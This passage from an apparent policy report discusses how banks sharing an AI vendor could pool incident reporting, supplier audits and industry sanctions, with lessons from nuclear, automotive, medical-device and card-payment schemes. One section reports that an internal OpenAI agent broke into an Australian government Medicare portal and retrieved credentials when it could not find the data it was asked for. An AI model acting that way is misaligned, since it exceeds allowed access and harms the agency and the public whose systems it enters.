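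- a first notification within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it;
- an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notification;
- a final report, with the cause, within a month of the latest intermediate report.

The deadlines let a firm report a problem before it knows the cause. They also give the firm some incentive to delay classifying an incident as major, because the four-hour clock starts only when it does so.

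The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in the first year, or 0.18 per firm under DORA. Failures at third parties caused 29% of them, or about 980. "Third parties" includes other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology companies, so the figure doesn't measure faults by technology suppliers alone.

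When one event causes a major incident at several firms, each firm has to report it, so the incident total doesn't show how many separate failures occurred. The authorities acknowledge that a single failure can generate dozens of incidents. Suppose a cloud failure stops payments at 32 banks, while eight other banks each have an unrelated breakdown. The total is 40 incidents, 80% of them from a third party, although a third party caused only one of the nine failures. In February 2025 an outage in TARGET2, the system European banks use to settle large payments, contributed to one of the year's peaks in reported incidents.

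DORA lets a provider submit one report for all the affected firms under certain conditions, which would save the thirty-two banks from each filing their own. The authorities would improve the statistics more by publishing the number of distinct failures alongside the number of incidents. They plan to link incident reports more closely with the registers, which should make distinct failures easier to count.

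Compulsory reports can still be incomplete or inaccurate. The authorities left out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified in 2025 because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. Some of those incidents were probably still open, as firms had only until that date to finish reporting on incidents from December. Firms reported no costs for nearly 40% of incidents, and the authorities suspect that some left out staff time they should have counted. Some firms also entered a date in the field for the amount of money they had recovered.

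The bigger problem is that banks would almost certainly never report the complaints assistant's errors under DORA. A bank that gets one error every four weeks has no outage and only a handful of affected customers, so it has no major incident to report. The thirty-two banks together would misfile about 416 complaints in a year, but the thresholds apply to each firm separately. Even if all of them did report, the published figures would probably arrive too late to help, since the report on 2025 came out in June 2026.

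Rules written for AI also concentrate on severe harm. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and its definition excludes near misses. California's SB 53 covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, when an advanced model deceives its developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An error such as a misfiled complaint is far less serious than the events these laws describe. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted scheme for reporting near misses involving AI.

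So the forty banks need both kinds of reporting. A legal deadline suits a failure that stops payments, because supervisors need to know quickly and a bank has reasons to delay. Small errors that matter only in aggregate fit a confidential voluntary scheme better, since forcing banks to report each one within four hours would mostly produce careless forms. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to Regulation 376/2014, which already combines compulsory and voluntary reporting in EU aviation, requires the removal of identities and gives people who report protection from punishment.

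### The Medicare portal breach

Reporting deadlines matter most when the only party that knows about an incident would rather delay reporting it. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal AI agent that lacked the safeguards of its public models. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent couldn't find the figures, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

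Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
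| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard, nine days after the email | 92 |

(The Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News in *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives the date of the breach as 18 July. That may be a slip for 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

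OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

OpenAI spent at least 29 days gathering facts, but waiting doesn't seem to have made the notice accurate. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. Less than three weeks later, it said in a statement that the agent had retrieved credentials (reproduced in Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). If OpenAI had sent a short warning in August, Services Australia could have closed the portal and started its own investigation, and the correction would have arrived sooner.

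Under a rule like DORA's, which requires a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, OpenAI would have had to send the email by about 13 August. The rule wouldn't have helped earlier, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. OpenAI found it by reviewing billions of old test and training runs, a search it began after its models caused another incident in July. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

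The delay at the receiving end was shorter but easier to avoid. A public inbox that staff check once a day is a poor place to report a break-in, but developers are likely to use it if an agency doesn't publish a better address. The coordinating body could keep a list of duty contacts at every bank, vendor and developer, and send each contact a test message twice a year to see who answers.

Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it. Without waiting for a similar law, the forty banks can ask for a contract term that requires the vendor to report any incident affecting a bank's data or complaints within 24 hours of learning of it. The term would also require the vendor to seek the same promise from A. It should say that the first notice may be incomplete, so that the vendor doesn't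 delay it to perfect it.

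## Pooling audits and tests of upstream providers

The coordinating body learns from incident reports that A's model has gone wrong, but not whether A tests new versions properly before release or what A's engineers do with the letters they receive. To find out, someone has to visit A, read its records, question its staff and test its model. These checks give the banks independent assurance, whereas most firms in the UK survey relied on contracts and their vendors' own evidence.

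Firms that want better evidence about their suppliers can share the work of auditing them. Nuclear utilities send joint teams to their suppliers, car makers accept certificates from approved auditors, and medical device regulators in five countries use the same audit.

### What thirty-two audits would cost

Suppose an audit of A takes one bank 30 person-days. A pooled audit, which one team carries out for several customers, might take 60 days, because the team has more questions to cover. Each bank then spends two days checking whether the results apply to its own use. At $1,000 a day:

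| | Thirty-two separate audits | One pooled audit |
|---|---|---|
| Audit work | 32 × 30 = 960 days | 60 days |
| Review by the banks | Included | 32 × 2 = 64 days |
| Total | 960 days | 124 days |
| Total cost | $960,000 | $124,000 |
| Cost per bank | $30,000 | $3,875 |

Pooling also saves A time. If each audit occupies A's staff for ten days, thirty-two audits take 320 days. The banks start to save time once three of them pool, because they would spend 66 days working together instead of 90 working separately.

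But these savings assume that each bank would otherwise audit A, and most wouldn't. For them, the $3,875 for the pooled audit is a new expense on top of their $5,000 share of the $160,000 test. The total of $8,875 is still less than the $10,000 that each bank could save by getting A's faults repaired. However, at least 28 of the 32 banks would have to join for the audit and test together to pay off, compared with 16 for the test alone. Free-riding is therefore a bigger danger here, unless a law requires banks to audit important suppliers. Each bank would then be choosing between paying $3,875 for the pooled audit and $30,000 for its own.

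### Nuclear utilities audit together

Every American nuclear utility once audited every supplier of safety-related parts, an expensive arrangement that Larson recalls in *Supplier Oversight Challenges*. One or two auditors would finish in a day or two, and suppliers employed full-time staff to escort customers around.

In 1989, nuclear utilities formed what is now the Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC). Its members include all US nuclear utilities and several from abroad, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *Nuclear Procurement Issues Corporation (NUPIC) and Industry Interactions*. The NRC relies on NUPIC's audits to check suppliers' quality programmes. In 1990, the industry also promised to examine how suppliers design, make and test parts, instead of mainly reading their paperwork.

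A supplier needs at least five nuclear customers to qualify for a joint audit. Under the same rule, the forty banks could jointly audit A and B but not any of the banks' ten vendors, because each vendor has only four customers.

Larson (2022), in *Audit Team & Supplier Interface*, sets out the steps:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 90 days before | The team leader notifies members and asks the supplier's customers what to examine |
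| 30 days before | The leader sends out a plan and checks the team's qualifications |
| Audit week | The team works on site from Monday and goes over the facts with the supplier every day |
| Straight afterwards | Affected members hear about significant findings |
| Within 30 days | The supplier receives the report |
| By day 40 | The leader submits the full report and checklist for members |
| Every 120 days after that | The leader updates members on unresolved findings |
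| After 365 days | The leader has to justify any finding that is still open |

Seriously overdue corrections go to NUPIC's steering committee. The team separates findings, which require the supplier to identify a cause and report back, from lesser deficiencies, which auditors check at the next audit. The banks should adopt NUPIC's practice of requesting questions 90 days before an audit. Otherwise, an audit team could spend a week at A and never ask about fraud complaints.

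NUPIC carried out 134 audits with 613 findings in 2011, 133 with 597 in 2012, and 135 with 519 in 2013, an average of about 4.3 findings per audit. Findings may have fallen because suppliers improved or because auditors became more lenient, but the totals are not enough to tell which. Problems with records and documents were the most common type, so auditors evidently still gave a good deal of attention to paperwork.

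The programme is now smaller, with about 90 audits and ten supplier surveys a year, according to *參加 NUPIC(核能採購議題公司)定期會議* (林, 2025), a Taiwanese engineer's report on a members' meeting. NUPIC also rates suppliers by colour, with red the worst. At the time of the meeting, 19 suppliers were rated yellow and three red, and members decided to carry out extra audits of seven of them.

NUPIC discourages free-riding by scoring its members as well. Members must contribute auditors' time, and their scores cover how they plan and finish audits, whether they attend meetings, and what suppliers think of them. In the first four months of 2025, three of the 21 US members and five of the 12 international members scored below the target of 92. A bank could more easily avoid contributing if the coordinating body asked only for a fee.

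Some of NUPIC's difficulties would probably recur with AI. Suppliers complained that large teams asked for the same documents and interviews more than once. Because of US export controls, 3M would not admit an international member to one audit, and another international member could join an audit of Cameron only as a trainee. A model developer could raise similar security objections to visitors from thirty-two banks.

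A joint audit doesn't relieve a utility of responsibility. Each utility has to approve the audit before using the supplier, according to BIC Magazine's *Conco's division gets on NUPIC supplier approval list*. The regulator, the NRC, also checks, though not often. In its 2025 fiscal year, it carried out 13 supplier inspections and observed one NUPIC audit, roughly 1% of the audits NUPIC does in a year.

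### Car suppliers share their certificates

Car makers send suppliers confidential designs and prototypes, so they want to know whether the suppliers can protect them. They check this through the Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange (TISAX), which belongs to the ENX Association, a non-profit organisation of car makers, suppliers and national industry associations.

The supplier first registers and defines which parts of its business the assessment will cover. It assesses itself against a catalogue that draws on ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, and then chooses an auditor from ENX's approved list. The most demanding of the three assessment levels normally involves a site visit.

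The auditor interviews staff and reviews documents. If the auditor finds gaps, the supplier writes a plan to correct them and can receive a temporary label until a follow-up assessment. According to *TISAX*, a page by the approved auditor DNV, the auditor uploads the report and ENX issues the labels, which usually last three years.

According to ENX Association's *Assessed once*, the supplier decides which other registered companies receive a standard summary of its results. Car makers can accept this because a supplier that keeps its results secret risks losing their business. But an AI supplier would risk little by refusing to show its results to one small bank.

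### Device regulators accept one audit

A company that sells heart monitors in several countries might have to prepare for a different inspection in each. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit covers the requirements of regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The manufacturer hires an auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditors check the manufacturer's quality system against the international standard ISO 13485 and the rules of every member country where it sells.

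Each regulator receives the report and decides what to do with it. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may accept it in place of a routine inspection, according to its *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* (2025). The EU only observes the programme.

Manufacturers were slow to volunteer. RAPS (2015), a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported about ten completed audits by July 2015, a year and a half into the pilot. The permanent programme began in early 2017 with 229 sites. In *Remarks by Associate Commissioner Mark Abdoo at the MDSAP Forum*, Abdoo (2022) partly attributes its later growth to Canada's decision to make the audit compulsory for most classes of device in 2019. The number of sites rose from 793 at the end of 2017 to 3,734 in the first quarter of 2019, which suggests that many manufacturers joined shortly before they had to.

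The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) reports that by May 2025 the programme had 7,357 active sites and 15 auditing organisations, which had completed 31,426 audits in 82 countries since January 2018. *MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) reports that Brazil may also make the audit compulsory for foreign manufacturers.

The three schemes give different people control:

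| | Nuclear utilities | Car industry | Device regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits | Members' staff | A company ENX has approved | An organisation the regulators have approved |
| Who chooses the auditor | The members | The supplier | The manufacturer |
| Who pays | The members | The supplier | The manufacturer |
| Who sees the results | The members | Companies the supplier chooses | The participating regulators |
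| Why the supplier agrees | Utilities must check whoever makes safety-related parts | Car makers ask for the label | Canada requires it; it replaces some inspections elsewhere |

In each case, the supplier has a good reason to let the auditors in. The thirty-two banks could easily copy NUPIC's timetable, but they would still need to give A a reason to cooperate.

### European banks audit cloud companies

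Banks have already pooled audits of suppliers as large as any model developer. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse started in 2017, brings together several dozen European banks, insurers and other financial firms. Their internal auditors have jointly examined Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. The cloud companies have a clear incentive to take part, because EU rules require banks to secure audit rights before moving critical work to a cloud.

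The same rules allow pooled audits and certificates, but a bank can't rely on certificates alone indefinitely for critical functions. The bank must check that an audit covers the systems it uses, and keep the right to ask for a wider scope and to audit the provider itself.

A cloud audit covers areas such as access controls, data centres and recovery plans. It could find that A's model runs on well-protected servers without checking whether the model can recognise a stolen card, so auditors have to explicitly include the model in the audit.

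Under EU rules on subcontracting, a vendor's contract with a bank for a critical function must ensure that the vendor's subcontractors give the bank the same audit rights as the vendor does. If a bank treats complaints handling as critical, its vendor therefore has to obtain those rights from the upstream AI provider.

Nuclear utilities pass their quality requirements down the supply chain in much the same way. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Vendor Inspection Program* (2010), utilities bind their suppliers by contract, those suppliers bind their own, and so on. The audit also found that some suppliers didn't know all their obligations, and that the office responsible for routine inspections didn't know how many suppliers there were. A right that has to pass through several contracts can be left out of one of them, so the banks should ask for a copy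 of the clause that A signed.

### What exists for AI

Several schemes now offer some kind of assurance for AI. They vary in whether they reach the model developer:

| Scheme | What it examines | Does it reach A? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI | Yes, if A applies, but it doesn't certify the model |
| STAR for AI | Security and governance controls | Yes, if A takes part |
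| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company that offers it | Usually stops at the vendor |
| Health care test laboratories | A product's performance on patient data | Usually stop at the product, though they can test a model through it |
| UK AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium | Nothing directly; it works on the assurance profession | No |

Outside auditors issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which normally last three years, with yearly checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one, so the standard does reach large developers. But the certificate covers a developer's management system, and a developer can follow its risk assessment procedures properly and still release a model that misfiles fraud complaints.

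The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At the first level, a company answers a standard questionnaire about itself. The second level also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The underlying list of controls separates the duties of model developers from those of companies that build applications, so a bank can see which duties belong to each. The answers go into a public register, so the bank doesn't have to ask for them.

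AIUC-1 is more promising for the vendor's product because it includes technical tests as well as a document review. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, introduced it in 2025. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has good reason to want accurate tests.

However, that reason may not extend to A's mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by the same company, estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on three developers. It suggests that insurers consider excluding risks they can't yet insure, such as failures of upstream model providers. A bank could buy from a certified, insured vendor whose policy doesn't cover the fault all thirty-two banks share. The report also calls for programmes to accredit outside auditors, which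 is a sensible idea, though its lead company would probably benefit from them.

Health care has gone further with the idea of shared laboratories. In 2024 researchers proposed a national network of them in the medical journal *JAMA*, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, drafted rules for certifying such laboratories. Critics objected that large companies might judge their smaller rivals.

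There is a good case for testing medical AI on hospitals' own patients. Wong and colleagues (2021) checked a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, on more than 38,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while its developer had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The developer has since revised the tool.

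A laboratory can also test a model without asking its developer for permission. If A's terms allow it, the banks' coordinating body could send its invented complaints to A's model through the ordinary paid API and count the errors. These tests wouldn't show how A responds to reported faults or plans its updates, so the body would still need A to admit auditors.

In June 2026 the UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. Its aims, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), are to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption. The government's earlier plan for the consortium included a code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. These could help the banks choose an auditor, but they don't give the auditor access to A.

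### Who chooses and pays the auditor

TISAX, the single audit programme and ISO certification all let the audited company hire its auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may not be hired again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 factories, researchers and the state's pollution regulator placed about half of them at random under a different system. These factories were randomly assigned auditors instead of choosing their own. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

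Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new system responded to the more honest reports and cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters improved.

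This is unusually strong evidence, because factories were randomly assigned to the new system and so were unlikely to have been cleaner or better run to begin with. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from assigning auditors at random and how much from the repeated measurements or the pay. The factories also had a regulator to fear, whereas an AI supplier might ignore an honest report if it had no consequences.

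Evidence from other industries supports this. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when the same person had audited the factory before. The study was observational, so differences between factories could explain part of the pattern.

The banks could adopt the Gujarat system without much trouble. The coordinating body would keep a list of qualified auditors, pick one at random, and pay a fixed fee from the banks' contributions. A second team would then rerun a tenth of the tests. Repeating a test on a language model costs far less than sending technicians back to sample a factory chimney, but A would need to keep the tested version available. The list of auditors may be short at first. The body should exclude any firm that does a lot of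 other work for A.

Auditors who work for the customers are not paid by the supplier, but they can have other conflicts of interest. For example, a bank that has just spent two years moving its complaints handling onto A's model may not want its auditors to find that the move was a mistake.

### How shared audits fail

An audit is most likely to fail by examining the wrong thing. The nuclear industry is arguing about how specific an audit needs to be. In May 2025 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the regulator to endorse a method for buying safety-related parts from suppliers that meet ISO 9001, a general quality standard. The nuclear quality committee of ASME, the engineering society, opposed the proposal in a letter (ASME, 2025), and NUPIC told the regulator that it had not endorsed it.

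The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026) replies that the special nuclear rules reward "paperwork over performance" and push utilities towards buying ordinary parts and checking them afterwards, which it considers riskier. This is a reasonable warning against making an audit as specialised as possible. But the banks still need some specialised testing, because no general AI certificate covers whether an assistant can spot a report of a stolen card in a customer's letter. They could accept a general certificate for A's security and staff training, and spend the 60 audit days on fraud complaints, model updates and the handling of fault reports.

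An audit can also be out of date before anyone reads it. NUPIC normally audits a supplier every 36 months, with a grace period of up to 25%, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Minimize NUPIC Vendor Audit Frequency*. Audits can therefore be up to 45 months apart. That may be fine for a company that makes the same valve for decades, but if A replaced its model every six months, it would do so seven times in that period.

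Repeating the full audit for every version would cost too much. It makes more sense to audit A's procedures every two years and run the Sector Test Set on every new version. Any certificate should name the version the auditors tested, and the part covering the model should expire when A replaces that version.

Finally, pooling exposes every bank to the same mistake. Suppose any one audit has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If thirty-two banks audit separately, about six of them will miss it on average. With a pooled audit, there is an 80% chance that all the banks hear about the fault and a 20% chance that none do. The average number of misled banks is the same, but at least one of the separate audits would almost certainly find the fault if they were independent, and A could then repair it for everybody.

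In practice, separate auditors would read many of the same documents and probably overlook some of the same things. The banks can still recover part of the lost protection by hiring a second team from a different firm for 30 days, without showing it the first team's report. If the two teams' errors were independent, the chance of both missing the fault would be 4%, compared with 20% for one team. The total would rise to 154 days, less than a sixth of the original 960.

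The two days of review at each bank matter for the same reason. A bank that spends them running its own old complaints through the model might notice something both teams missed. If a bank just files the summary, its staff may start to dismiss errors because A has passed its audit. The coordinating body should therefore reopen an audit whenever incident reports contradict it.

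## Giving an industry body private sanctions

If the auditors find that A has no proper way of handling the faults its customers report, and A ignores the finding, the banks need somebody who can penalise A. Some industries have created this power themselves through contracts, insurance and embarrassment, without a new law.

They have mostly used it on their own members. A supplier outside the group is harder to punish:

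| Lever | Against one of the forty banks | Against developer A |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | Hurts if the bank loses something it can't get elsewhere | Impossible, since A isn't a member |
| Ratings | Embarrass a chief executive in front of rivals | May put off other buyers, if they are public |
| Insurance terms | Can raise the bank's premium | Work if A, or A's customers, need the cover |
| Withdrawal of a certificate | Matters if a supervisor or customers ask for it | Matters if buyers insist on it |
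| Refusal to buy | Little use | Costs A very little |
| Rules in a contract | Can include fines that members accept on joining | Bind A only if it signs |

### How nuclear operators grade one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission told the US nuclear industry to police its own standards as well as obey the government's. By December, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has no legal authority over the utilities and relies on peer pressure and shared experience, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

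The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. At that time, an INPO team of about 20 people evaluated each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

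The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a dinner, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

The grades also affected how much utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own together, covers damage to their plants and the cost of long shutdowns. It charged less for sites with good grades. NEIL also required each utility to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever left. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry insurance for cleaning up after an accident, so they can't go without it.

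*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study based on more than a hundred interviews, credits INPO with much of the improvement in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all the utilities. Rees found that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of these methods came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that a senior executive at the company forwarded to the regulator, the NRC (Austin, 1988).

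| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant a 5 |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and gives it a 4 |
| 24 March 1987 | The NRC hears that operators are sleeping in the control room |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders a shutdown |
| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
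| January 1988 | Pate writes to the company's board |
| April 1989 | The NRC lets the plant restart |

INPO pressed the company for 27 months before the shutdown. The Deepwater commission described a 5 as a grade that triggers a shutdown, but the plant kept running for more than a year after its first 5. The commission also wrote that INPO's concerns had prompted the NRC's order. Pate instead attributed the order to reports of sleeping operators, which he traced to six General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make its operators more professional. They complained to the company's managers without result, then told the NRC. An NRC notice confirms that the order came only a week after the tip.

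INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. It formed a panel of five industry advisers at Philadelphia Electric's request. The company kept blaming its operators, while the panel and INPO blamed senior management. In December 1987, the chief operating officer at first resisted showing INPO the company's internal investigation. INPO's reviewer eventually read the interviews, which included allegations of rubber-band fights, video games and one occasion when everybody in the control room was asleep.

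Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. By then the company had good reason to listen, because it couldn't restart the plant without the NRC's permission. The shutdown cost it about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

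So INPO identified the right problem early, but the company didn't make drastic changes until the regulator had closed the plant. Without the engineers, the NRC might have acted much later.

### Does peer pressure need a regulator?

Some people in the industry thought the regulator mattered less. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and private peer review rather than federal authority or penalties. It notes that US reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. INPO may not account for all of that improvement, because utilities also earn more when their reactors are running, and there was no group of US reactors without INPO for comparison.

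Peer pressure may well be enough for a utility that wants to improve, but on its own it didn't persuade Philadelphia Electric's managers, who were defensive for years.

A private body can also weaken the regulator it relies on. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1991. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of management inspection because INPO was doing something similar. In about 12 cases over two years, it also decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. Those warnings were confidential, so the public heard nothing. A bank supervisor could easily cut back in the same ways if the banks' coordinating body seemed competent.

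The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised some of INPO's inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. INPO has also proved hard to copy. The Deepwater commission recommended a similar body for offshore oil, separate from the industry's lobby group. Five years later, the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016) was still urging the industry to adopt that recommendation. Oil companies compete with each other and guard their technology, whereas regulation had limited competition between nuclear utilities. The forty banks are more like oil companies in this respect.

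### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without penalties. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. For example, companies had to work continuously on reducing waste, but each one chose its own target.

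Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it hadn't expelled anyone when King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The number of these firms that were members rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

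Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, King and Lenox weighted the pounds of each of 246 chemicals by the smallest accidental spill that the government requires companies to report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

They also had to allow for each plant's size and what it made. For each branch of the industry in each year, they estimated normal emissions as α + β₁s + β₂s², where s is the plant's number of employees and α, β₁ and β₂ are fitted to the data. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and normal emissions. They combined these scores for each firm and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

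At the start, members polluted more than similar firms. In the main analysis, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved only at their earlier pace. King and Lenox concluded that the programme had attracted poor performers, who could benefit from its reputation without doing much.

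The finding that members did worse than non-members is less secure than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though this test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

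### Later evidence on Responsible Care

A firm's reasons for joining might also affect its pollution, so later researchers looked for ways to separate the effect of joining from the effect of those reasons. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. In one method, they used a firm's membership of the association before the programme existed to predict whether it would take part. They estimated that Responsible Care raised weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9% compared with similar plants.

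The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. Using a second method, they also estimated a reduction, but of only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would be about 15% from the same starting point.

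The two results may differ because an explosion kills a company's own workers, wrecks its plant and appears on the news, which gives managers good reasons to use whatever safety advice the programme offers. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, few of whom notice. If this explanation is right, the banks should expect voluntary rules to work better for failures that stop payments than for misfiled fraud complaints, which mostly harm the customer.

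The programme's representative defended it in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a security programme now included outside verification. Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. Outside auditors now check nearly 1,200 facilities, by the industry's own count in the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

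Certification doesn't seem to have made much difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These studies can't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that the banks shouldn't expect much from an audit if nothing happens to a company that fails it.

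King and Lenox proposed that "informed outsiders" administer penalties, since rivals might go easy on each other or use penalties to harm a competitor. King later expressed a similar view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, saying that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use outside checkers.

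### How card networks enforce a standard

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can impose a penalty that most businesses can't ignore. In December 2004, the main networks agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a common set of rules for protecting card details that covers any business that stores, processes or transmits them. A council that the networks founded in 2006 now maintains the standard, but each network enforces it through contracts.

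A shop has a contract with the bank that collects its card payments, and that bank has a contract with the card network. Large shops generally need an outside assessment every year, while small ones answer a questionnaire. If criminals steal card numbers from a shop that has broken the rules, the network can charge the bank, which usually passes the charge on to the shop. The last resort is to stop the shop from taking cards.

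The networks have used this power on suppliers too. In 2005, a break-in at CardSystems, which processed payments for shops, exposed about 40 million card accounts. Visa and American Express announced that they would stop letting it handle their transactions, and another company bought it within months. Visa was gentler with Heartland, a much larger processor that disclosed a huge breach in January 2009. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies but let it keep processing payments, and restored it to the list about two months later. Heartland had passed an assessment before the breach was discovered, so the certificate had been poor protection.

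This arrangement doesn't transfer well to the forty banks. A shop obeys Visa because it needs access to Visa's network. In the AI supply chain, A controls access to the AI model, so the banks are in the shop's position.

A cloud company could in principle refuse to offer models that lack fixed versions or published test results, but it earns money from those models and may have invested in their developers. Banks had more control over card payments because they owned Visa and Mastercard when the networks agreed on the standard, whereas they don't own A's data centres.

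### Penalties for the banks themselves

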